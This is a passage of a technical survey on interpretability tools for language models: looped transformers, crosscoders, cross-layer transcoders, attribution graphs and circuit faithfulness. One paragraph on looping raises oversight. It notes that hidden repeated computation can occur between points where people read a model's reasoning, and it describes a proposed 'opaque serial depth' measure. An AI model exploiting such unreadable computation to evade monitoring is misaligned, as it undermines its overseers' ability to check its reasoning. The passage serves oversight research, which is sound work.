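Looping breaks the assumption that each layer has a single place in the order of computation. If layers 20 to 40 run twice, layer 40 can affect layer 20, because layer 20 runs again afterwards. The simplest fix is to *unroll* the loop and treat each pass as a separate set of layers. GLM-5.4 then has 106 layers. An ablation must also specify which pass it applies to, because changing a neuron's weights affects every pass.

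Unrolling is harder when the number of passes varies. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes a model that runs its middle layers three times per token, and a research version in which the number of passes can vary. With one pass, the research version could solve tasks that take people 16 seconds without writing out its reasoning. With three passes, this rose to 37 seconds. Its score on a test of serial reasoning kept rising up to ten passes, twice as many as in training. Its scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve, which suggests that extra passes help a model combine facts but not store more of them.

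A dictionary trained on a looped transformer's first pass may not fit the tenth. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) gives some reason to think it might, since the unembedding can turn the state after each loop into a prediction of the same next token. But states can represent the next token in the same way and still represent intermediate results differently.

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) found that later loops can also overwrite correct partial solutions, and even finished ones. The paper adds a connection that learns which earlier states to keep. With it, a model with only 7 million parameters kept improving on hard Sudoku puzzles beyond 20,000 effective steps. Some of that gain may come from repeated corrections rather than one long chain of deductions.

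Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers, responding to concerns about Astra, said they had limited its use of looping. Raschka points out that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do. The important quantity for oversight is therefore how much a model can compute between points where people can read its reasoning. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring this as the length of the longest path through the computation that avoids any such point. The measure counts passes through layers rather than distinct layers, so running one layer three times adds as much depth as running three separate layers.

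## Crosscoders: one dictionary for several layers

A *crosscoder* is a sparse dictionary trained jointly on the activations of several layers. It removes the need to match features between separate SAEs, because each feature covers all the layers. For every token, a feature has a single strength across all layers, but its direction can differ from layer to layer. A feature whose direction changes between layers can therefore remain one feature, whereas the multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues uses fixed directions and may split it into several.

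### Encoder, decoder and loss

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, partly to find features in cross-layer superposition. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the encoder multiplies each layer's vector by its own matrix, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} E_\ell h_\ell + b\Big).$$

This gives one list of feature strengths, $z$, for all the layers together. The decoder uses that list to reconstruct each layer:

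$$\hat h_\ell = D_\ell z + c_\ell.$$

Column $i$ of $D_\ell$, written $d_{i,\ell}$, is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. Its length shows how much the feature contributes to the reconstruction of that layer. Late layers have larger activations, so the researchers rescale each layer before training to give them all similar weight. Training then minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \|d_{i,\ell}\|.$$

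The sparsity penalty has to include the lengths of the decoder vectors. Otherwise the crosscoder could halve every strength and double every decoder vector, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Another option is to join a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and penalise its length. Suppose a "panic" feature has length 1 at each of four layers. The sum of the lengths is 4, the same as the total penalty for four separate SAEs with a "panic" feature each. The joined vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, so spreading the feature over four layers would halve the penalty. Summing the lengths avoids this reduction, which makes the loss comparable to that of separate SAEs and helps the crosscoder learn features that belong to a single layer. However, the joined version needs fewer active features for the same reconstruction error, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest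 that it may be preferable when layer-specific features don't matter.

Either way, a penalty on length can erase a feature from layers where it is weak. In the summed version, if a feature has strength 1 and its true length at some layer is $s$, the best decoder length $w$ minimises $(s-w)^2 + \lambda w$. This gives $w = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of length 0.08 disappears from that layer's reconstruction.

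*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found this problem in crosscoders trained on two models instead of several layers. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the penalty made some features look unique to one model although both had them. BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and needs no length penalty, largely fixed the problem. A decoder vector of length zero is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the feature.

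### Acausal and causal versions

The crosscoder described so far is *acausal*, because a feature's strength depends on all layers at once. A feature's contribution to the reconstruction of layer 5 can therefore depend on what layer 60 computed. This doesn't matter for describing which features a text activates, but it makes the features unsuitable as steps in a computation that runs from layer 5 to layer 60. Causal versions restrict which layers each feature can read from and write to.

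| Version | Each feature reads | Each feature reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | The residual stream at one layer | The residual stream at that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

A strictly causal feature predicts only what the network computes after the point where the feature reads. A crosscoder with such features is better known as a *cross-layer transcoder*. It can't capture what attention computes, so researchers have to handle attention separately, for example by freezing the attention patterns.

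Causal crosscoders can make circuits much simpler. Suppose that features 1 and 2 persist through five layers, and the MLPs of the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3. Training a separate SAE for each layer would produce 13 features, and most connections would only link a feature to its copy in the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would produce three features. If a feature at layer 10 responds to a direction that belongs to a feature from layer 1, a researcher could trace it straight back to layer 1. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this shortcut probably describes a different causal process from the one in the network.

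In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes when to break a line in fixed-width text. Ten features represented the number of characters in the current line, each covering a different range, such as 35 to 55. Together they traced a curve in a six-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Moving the activations to another point on the curve changed whether the model broke the line. No single attention head's output varied enough to produce the whole curve, so many heads each contributed a piece. The researchers started from the crosscoder's features, but a single curve described the mechanism more simply than ten separate features did.

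### Results on an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. A crosscoder takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs that each have the same number of features as the crosscoder, so the result depends on whether the comparison holds training compute or the total number of features equal.

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the separate SAEs, so many features at different layers must be near-copies of one another. But at large budgets it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. The crosscoder needed clearly fewer active features to describe a token across the whole model, because a feature that persists through all 18 layers counts once in a crosscoder and up to 18 times in separate SAEs.

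The researchers also tried to save compute by limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. As the window grew from one layer to all 18, the loss changed roughly linearly, so no window size gave most of the benefit for a fraction of the compute. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute. Most features had their longest decoder vector at one layer, but for many the length fell off gradually and was still substantial at most or all layers. This may explain these results, since any window would cut some of those features off. Covering every layer of a hundred-layer model takes a lot of compute, and the crosscoders in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection cover only four layers.

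Weakly causal crosscoders used compute slightly more efficiently than acausal ones and slightly less efficiently than SAEs. However, they needed three to four times as many features as acausal crosscoders to reach the same loss. One likely reason is that an acausal feature can combine information from all layers, while a weakly causal dictionary may need another feature wherever a later layer adds something new. The compute figures come from a simple implementation, in which the decoder uses most of the compute. A faster implementation could skip inactive features in the decoder, which might make weakly causal crosscoders more compute-efficient than SAEs.

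### Why directions drift

For most features, the decoder vectors at different layers were much more similar than chance would predict. Their directions still changed substantially, even across layers where their norms stayed large. One feature kept a fairly stable direction, while another persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. If the residual stream only carried features forward, their directions would not change.

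To look for a cause, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the activations before and after a single MLP. The encoder read only the residual stream before the MLP, while the decoder reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. Those only in the output were newly computed and often more abstract than their inputs. For example, a feature for uniqueness received input from features for individual words such as "special" and "particular".

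The features that appeared both before the MLP and in its output may explain the drift. Their directions in the two places were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was low and varied widely. MLPs therefore seem to copy many features along a different axis without changing their meaning, which rotates the features' overall directions in the residual stream.

Two newer studies measured drift without training a dictionary. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, estimated directions for 17 concepts in 29 models by taking the average activation on sentences with the concept and subtracting the average on sentences without it. He divided each model into stretches of layers around the points where this direction best separated the two kinds of sentence. The cosine between a concept's direction at the start of a stretch and its direction at the end averaged only 0.285. Estimation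 noise alone would have left it at about 0.97.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 between neighbouring layers for mathematical concepts. If every layer turned a vector by that much in an unrelated direction, the cosine would fall to about 0.28 after 11 layers. But much of the drift was shared across concepts. A linear map between two layers, fitted on 75% of the concepts, was used to predict the vectors of the rest. For layers four apart, the predictions had cosines of 0.79 to 0.91 with the true vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when assuming no drift. A standard crosscoder can't take advantage of this shared drift, because it learns each feature's direction at each layer separately.

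### Do crosscoder features depend on many layers?

Demou and colleagues argue that standard crosscoders mostly fail to find cross-layer features. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four models, using BatchTopK to keep an average of 64 features active per token. They then compared two measures of how widely a feature spreads. *Norm coherence* uses the lengths of the decoder vectors:

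$$c^{\text{norm}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d_{i,\ell}\|}{\max_\ell \|d_{i,\ell}\|}.$$

It is 1 if the feature appears at a single layer and 8 if it is equally strong at all eight. *Functional coherence* has the same form, but replaces each length with a sensitivity:

$$S_{i,\ell} = \text{average of } \left|\frac{z_i(h) - z_i(h \text{ without layer } \ell)}{z_i(h)}\right|, \qquad c^{\text{func}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_{i,\ell}}{\max_\ell S_{i,\ell}}.$$

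Here "without layer $\ell$" means that the layer's vector is set to zero at the crosscoder's input. Suppose that zeroing one layer weakens a feature by 80%, zeroing either of two others weakens it by 10%, and zeroing any of the remaining five has no effect. The feature's functional coherence is then $(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/0.8 = 1.25$, even if its decoder vectors are equally long at all eight layers, which gives it a norm coherence of 8.

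In Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7, but average functional coherence was only about 2. Most features thus depend on one or two layers, although their decoder vectors have large norms in almost every layer.

The gap is not very surprising, because norm coherence describes which layers a feature's decoder writes to, while functional coherence describes which layers its encoder reads from. If "panic" is present at eight layers, the encoder can recognise it from just one of them. Weakly causal crosscoders read from only one layer by design, so all their features have a functional coherence of 1, however many layers they reconstruct. These crosscoders also had no penalty on long decoder vectors. A low functional coherence therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent from the other layers.

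The crosscoders also did poorly on other tests, which is stronger evidence of a problem. Demou and colleagues chose the single feature that best predicted each label in six text classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. The table gives the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100.

| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
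|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders also reconstructed activations less accurately than the SAEs on all four models. This is consistent with the results from the 18-layer model. If each layer's SAE has as many features as the whole crosscoder, the two methods use roughly equal compute, and Lindsey and colleagues also found that crosscoders performed worse at equal compute.

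### Factorisation and masking

*Fmxcoders*, short for factorised masked crosscoders, change both the weights and the training. A standard encoder stores an independent vector for every feature at every layer. An fmxcoder instead computes the weight for dimension $j$ of the residual stream, feature $i$ and layer $\ell$ from three small matrices:

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j B_i C_\ell),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The decoder has the same form. All features share the matrix $C_\ell$, so changing it during training moves every feature's vector at layer $\ell$. In GPT-2 small, $C_\ell$ has only 125 numbers. A feature's own matrix $B_i$ has 6,100, almost as many as the 6,144 that a standard encoder uses for one feature over eight layers. The factorisation therefore ties the layers together without making the crosscoder smaller, which should suit features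 whose directions drift together.

*Masking* encourages features to read from more layers. During training, it sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability, independently for every layer and token, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. Masking a layer removes any feature that reads only that layer, but just weakens a feature that reads all eight.

Without masking, factorisation reduced the reconstruction error by roughly 30% to 50% compared with standard crosscoders, though on Gemma 2 2B the error was still higher than the SAEs'. Crosscoders with both masking and factorisation had 3 to 13 times as many features that a language model classified as representing a meaningful concept, such as US states and cities. In Gemma 2 2B, the number rose from 405 to 3,319. The number of features for surface patterns, such as digits or closing brackets, also rose in three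 of the four models.

Functional coherence rose only when factorisation and masking were combined, from about 2 to about 4. Factorisation alone left it near 2 but gave the best F1 scores, and adding masking lowered those scores by 5 to 9 points. So the improvement in classification does not come from features that depend on more layers. Standard crosscoders probably score poorly more because they learn each layer's weights independently than because each feature reads few layers.

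### Does masking find cross-layer features or force them to spread?

Masking directly rewards features that read several layers, so we would expect it to raise functional coherence whether or not the model computes its features across layers. In tests on Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose steadily with the masking probability, from about 2 without masking to about 4 at 10%. The language model was the same each time, so these averages partly reflect the masking probability, and we can't use them to determine how many layers a typical feature of the model spans.

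On the other hand, masking can't make a feature readable at a layer that contains no information about it. Some features kept a functional coherence of 1.0 even with masking, and many features with high coherence represent recognisable concepts. Masking most likely makes the encoder read persistent features at more of the layers where they are already present, while making features that are readable at only one layer harder to keep. Losing some useful single-layer features would also explain the lower F1 scores.

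A feature can also have high functional coherence whether later layers merely carried it forward or several layers built it together. Distinguishing these cases would require an intervention on the language model, such as cutting the path between two layers, which Demou and colleagues did not try. They also trained each version only once per model and did not test more than eight layers.

### How crosscoder features interact

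Even a crosscoder with well-chosen features doesn't explain how an MLP computes one feature from others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how much this leaves unexplained in a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories. Its acausal crosscoder covered 17 points before and after the attention blocks and MLPs. Each MLP neuron's input is roughly a sum of contributions from the active features. If a single feature dominated each neuron's input, researchers could follow features through the MLP one at a time.

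In a standard crosscoder, the feature that contributed most to a neuron supplied only 30% of the total contribution on average. Keeping only that feature at each neuron in the second layer retained 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. When crosscoders were trained with a moderate penalty on all contributions except the largest, the top feature alone retained 63%. The interactions between features therefore depend partly on how the crosscoder is trained, and if it is trained only to reconstruct activations, explaining most of them requires a separate circuit analysis.

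## How cross-layer transcoders shorten the chain

A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) is a strictly causal crosscoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If ten consecutive layers write "panic" to the stream, a CLT can use one feature for all of them. *Per-layer transcoders* (PLTs), which each predict one MLP's output from its own input, need a chain of ten features. Ameisen and colleagues based their circuit-tracing method on CLTs mainly for this reason.

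### Encoder, decoders and loss

Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads, and $y_\ell$ that MLP's output. The CLT has its own set of features at each layer, with strengths

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E_\ell\, x_\ell).$$

JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A PLT can use the same encoder. The difference lies in the decoder, which in a CLT adds up contributions from the features of all layers up to $\ell$:

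$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D_{k\to\ell}\, z_k.$$

As in other crosscoders, a feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. For a model with 17 MLPs, a CLT has 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for a set of PLTs. Because of these extra parameters, training a CLT takes a lot of compute.

Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y_\ell - y_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|d_{i,\ell}\|\, z_{i,\ell}\big),$$

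where $d_{i,\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ into one long vector. The tanh function levels off at 1, so making a clearly active feature even stronger costs almost nothing. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active features.

Like the joined version of the crosscoder penalty, the CLT penalty favours merging features across layers. With $c = 1$, four PLT features of strength 1 and length 1 incur a penalty of $4\tanh(1) \approx 3.05$, while one CLT feature that replaces all four incurs $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. The penalty is about two thirds lower whether or not the four layers depended on one another in the original model.

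Some features never activate on any text. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) use a third loss term to penalise features whose input stays far below the threshold.

### The replacement model

A trained CLT can replace all the MLPs at once. In the resulting *replacement model*, attention works as usual, but the CLT's prediction $\hat y_\ell$ replaces each MLP's output. This is a hard test because the CLT was trained on the original model's activations, and its input now comes from a residual stream that contains its own earlier errors.

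Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The replacement model built from the 18-layer model's largest CLT matched the original's most likely token on 50% of the test prompts. The share would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers excluded trivial continuations by selecting prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

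The same CLT had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token, or about five per MLP. For Haiku, the largest CLT had an error of 21.7% with 235 active features. Even with three times as many features, the CLT described the larger model less accurately.

### Matching the original on one prompt

A replacement model that gets half the test prompts wrong can't explain why the original model gave a particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. They run the original model on the prompt once and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and its MLP outputs. They then freeze the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values. At every layer and token, they also add the error that the CLT made there,

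$$\epsilon_\ell = y_\ell - \hat y_\ell,$$

as a constant vector. All activations and logits now match the original model exactly.

This match is not evidence that the CLT is good. A CLT with no features would produce the same match, because its error vectors would contain the complete MLP outputs. The quality of the explanation depends on how much of the computation runs through features rather than errors.

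The match also holds only for the unaltered prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

### Edges between features

The local replacement model yields an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Each edge measures one node's direct contribution to another.

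A feature $s$ in layer $k$ with strength $a_s$ adds the vector $a_s d_{s,\ell}$ to the MLP output of every layer $\ell$ from $k$ onwards. A feature $t$ in a later layer $m$, at the same token or a later one, can read whatever reaches the residual stream before layer $m$'s MLP. Between the two features, the vector either stays in the residual stream or passes through attention heads. Each head multiplies it by an attention weight and by a matrix that determines what the head copies.

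Normally these steps aren't linear, because attention weights depend on the stream, and normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole stream. If $s$ became stronger, both could change. Once they are constants, each route from $s$ to $t$ is a product of fixed matrices, and the sum over all routes is a single matrix $J_{\ell\to m}$. The edge weight is then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=k}^{m-1} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_{\ell\to m}\, e_t,$$

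where $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. Doubling $a_s$ doubles the edge. The total input to $t$, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. Effects that pass through other MLPs appear in the graph as paths through other features. Freezing attention has a cost, however: the graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that token.

For a PLT, the sum has only one term, because the feature writes to one layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler version on Google's Gemma 3 4B. Suppose $s$ is in layer 3 with strength 2, $t$ is in layer 6, and the terms for layers 3, 4 and 5 are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The CLT gives one edge of $2 \times (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2$. With PLTs, the feature in layer 3 has a direct edge of $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, and the other 0.6 has to arrive through features in layers 4 and 5.

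A single backward pass from node $t$ gives the edges into $t$ from all earlier nodes, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), computing a graph took from a few seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Each graph included only the 7,500 most influential features.

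Part of each edge does not depend on the prompt. If $s$ acts on $t$ only through the residual stream, without attention, the weight between them is the product of $e_t$ with the sum of the decoder vectors in between. These are virtual weights like those between whole layers. In principle they could describe circuits for all prompts at once, but many of them never affect anything. In the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues call this *interference*. They could remove much of it by weighting each connection by how strongly its two features activate together, but the result then depends heavily on these coactivation statistics. A graph for one prompt mostly avoids the problem because it includes only features that are active on that prompt.

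### Influence and path length

A direct edge leaves out everything that a node does through intermediate nodes. To include these indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. Let $A$ be the matrix of these rescaled edges, with one row per target and one column per source. Then $A^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

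$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series ends after finitely many terms, because edges only run forwards through the network.

Consider a graph with an embedding E, an error node R, two features P and Q, and an output token Y. P receives 3 from E. Q receives 4 from P and 1 from R. Y receives 2 from Q, −1 from P and 1 from E. After rescaling, and with the nodes in the order E, R, P, Q, Y, the matrix is

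$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0.2&0.8&0&0\\ 0.25&0&0.25&0.5&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row of each power of $A$ gives the influence on Y:

| Influence on Y | E | R | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ($A$) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Two steps ($A^2$) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Three steps ($A^3$) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total ($B$) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

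P has more influence than Q, although Q's direct edge to Y is twice as strong, because P also acts through Q. The average path length from the embedding to the output, weighted by influence, is

$$\frac{0.25\cdot 1 + 0.25\cdot 2 + 0.4\cdot 3}{0.9} \approx 2.17.$$

Suppose Q is only a copy of P at a later layer. A CLT could drop Q and let P write directly to the later layer. P's direct edge to Y would then be 0.65, the error's would be 0.1, and the average path length would fall to $(0.25 + 2 \cdot 0.65)/0.9 \approx 1.72$.

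Two scores use the same quantities. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that starts at embeddings rather than at errors, which is 0.9 here. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's direct input that does not come from errors, averaged over nodes with more weight on influential ones. Only Q has an error among its inputs, so this score is higher, at about 0.95.

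### Pruning

The influence scores also determine which parts of a graph researchers look at. The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by its rescaled weight times the influence of its target, and keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what is left. This typically leaves about one in 500 edges.

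The node threshold is a compromise. Ameisen and colleagues show its effect on one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes another invented acronym:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score here counts pruned nodes as errors. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but raises the unexplained share from 13% to 30%.

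### CLTs and PLTs compared

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) that had the same total number of features. The CLTs matched the original model's top token more often and reconstructed MLP outputs better for a given number of active features, and their features scored higher on two automated interpretability tests. Both types of transcoder did much better than the model's own neurons, even when the researchers ignored weak neuron activations.

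They also built graphs for 260 short passages from a public text collection. On average, more of the influence travelled along short paths in the CLT graphs than in the PLT graphs. Switching from PLTs to CLTs also improved the replacement and completeness scores more than any other change of method. Adding features helped a great deal too, but with diminishing returns.

The paper gives exact figures only for single examples. On an analogy about capitals, the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with the PLTs, while the completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

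Shorter paths may explain why only one of these scores differs much. If errors supply about 20% of every node's input, the share of influence over $n$ steps that doesn't come from errors is $0.8^n$. That is 0.60 for 2.3 steps and 0.44 for 3.7 steps, not far from the measured 0.61 and 0.37. This is only a rough check because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that a CLT could have a much better replacement score mainly because its paths have fewer steps at which errors can enter.

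Cross-layer transcoders take more compute per feature than per-layer transcoders, but they need far fewer features to reach the same quality. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders were better by some measures and comparable by others.

### The Copenhagen chain

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark", gives the clearest example of a shortened chain. The PLT graph contains a path of length 7 made of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features in layer 1 replace the whole path.

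Such chains are expected because this model's residual stream grows with depth and later layers have to keep amplifying any feature that is still needed. PLTs require a new feature for each amplification. The CLT can predict all of these amplifications from layer 1, because a strong Copenhagen feature there already indicates what the later MLPs will add.

Merging the steps saves researchers from having to match or group near-identical features. It also makes the chain less likely to break. If the PLTs miss just one of the Copenhagen features, a researcher working backwards from "Denmark" reaches an error node and has to stop.

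But in the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model also works this way, the CLT is *mechanistically unfaithful*, meaning that it produces the right activations through different steps. A short path in a CLT graph is therefore not evidence that the model took few steps.

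CLT features can't merge every step. Suppose a feature adds up its inputs from two digits and activates if the total is positive. If it responds to both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, because the same four inputs make up both pairs of sums. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't be computed directly from the digits. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36+59, the graph contains intermediate features for particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. These activate features for sums ending in 5, which combine with a parallel path that estimates the size of the sum to produce 95.

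### What independent groups found

Several groups have since trained their own CLTs, mostly on much smaller models than Haiku. The broadest comparison is a joint report from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs had better replacement scores than PLTs, even with the same number of parameters, but the PLTs were not dramatically worse.

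The joint report also tested ways to get the same benefit with less computation. *Skip transcoders* add a linear map from the MLP's input to its output, alongside the sparse features. On GPT-2 this lowered the reconstruction error of PLTs without improving their replacement scores, possibly because the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a skip PLT to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The gap between the predictions shrank by about 40%, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, which suggests that a replacement model can match the original model's predictions more closely while its features explain less of how it makes them.

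In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They report that CLT graphs generally need fewer nodes and edges than PLT graphs. Their published plot covers one prompt, again an invented acronym. On that prompt, skip connections helped both kinds of transcoder. This seems to contradict the GPT-2 result, but the plot measures how few features account for most of the influence, not the replacement score.

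*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduces open-source software for training CLTs. On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, their CLTs explained 70% to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These scores are higher than those in Ameisen and colleagues' example, but the models and prompts differ.

Harrasse and colleagues used CLTs to study how models handle English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained 12-layer models on text that was between 20% and 90% English. In every mixture, the middle layers mostly had features shared between languages, while features in the early and late layers were more specific to one language. Late-layer features received information about the language directly from early features and token embeddings. Replacing the late features of one language with those of another made the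 right word in the new language much more likely, but the model usually needed further changes to output exactly that word. This is evidence that interventions can confirm findings from CLT graphs, at least in small models.

In vision models, the results depend on the kind of token. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs on two 12-layer image models. The CLTs could replace MLPs without harming image classification mainly in the later layers. When they replaced MLPs only for the token that summarises the whole image, they could do so in all layers. For the tokens that represent patches of the image, each layer's output came mostly from features in that layer, whereas the summary token drew on many earlier layers. A CLT's connections between layers therefore probably add little for most tokens in these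 models.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* checked a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) against a circuit researchers already understood. When GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it should choose a number above 11. An earlier study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that promote years after the given one and suppress years before it. Goodfire's CLT had 589,824 features, with an average of 79 active per token, and its replacement model reached a token accuracy of 59%.

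Many of the CLT's features were clearly relevant, but together they gave a messier picture than the neurons. One of the most influential features mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. One promoted small numbers. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt and measured each one in isolation, which may explain some of the mess.

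Some of it may also come from the sparse features. The joint report describes a similar problem with addition, where another study had found that models represent numbers along a helix. Transcoders "shatter" such a shape into many narrow features because their training rewards preserving information but not geometry. The graph can then correctly show how the model added two particular numbers without revealing the general method it uses for all numbers.

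## Whether cross-layer transcoders skip intermediate steps

A CLT shortens a chain by letting one early feature predict what many later MLPs will add. If those MLPs only repeat "Copenhagen", the graph loses little. But an early feature could also predict the result of a real second step, and the graph would connect the inputs directly to that result. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that the usual training loss encourages this. If features A produce features B in the model, and B produce C, the CLT may show A producing both B and C, with no connection from B to C.

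Here, a circuit is faithful if the features it presents as causes match the intermediate steps that ablations of the original model would reveal. Ameisen and colleagues warned that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could reconstruct its training data perfectly and still compute a different function on other inputs. They hoped that varied training data and the requirement to reconstruct every layer, rather than only the final output, would keep the CLT's mechanisms similar to the original model's.

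### A network with a known second step

To test this on a known circuit, Lange and colleagues built a small network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and a residual stream, but no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

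Layer 1 has a single neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 when the first XOR is true, g + h is 1 when the second is true, and i is 1 only when both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, which makes it easy to check what a transcoder reads and writes.

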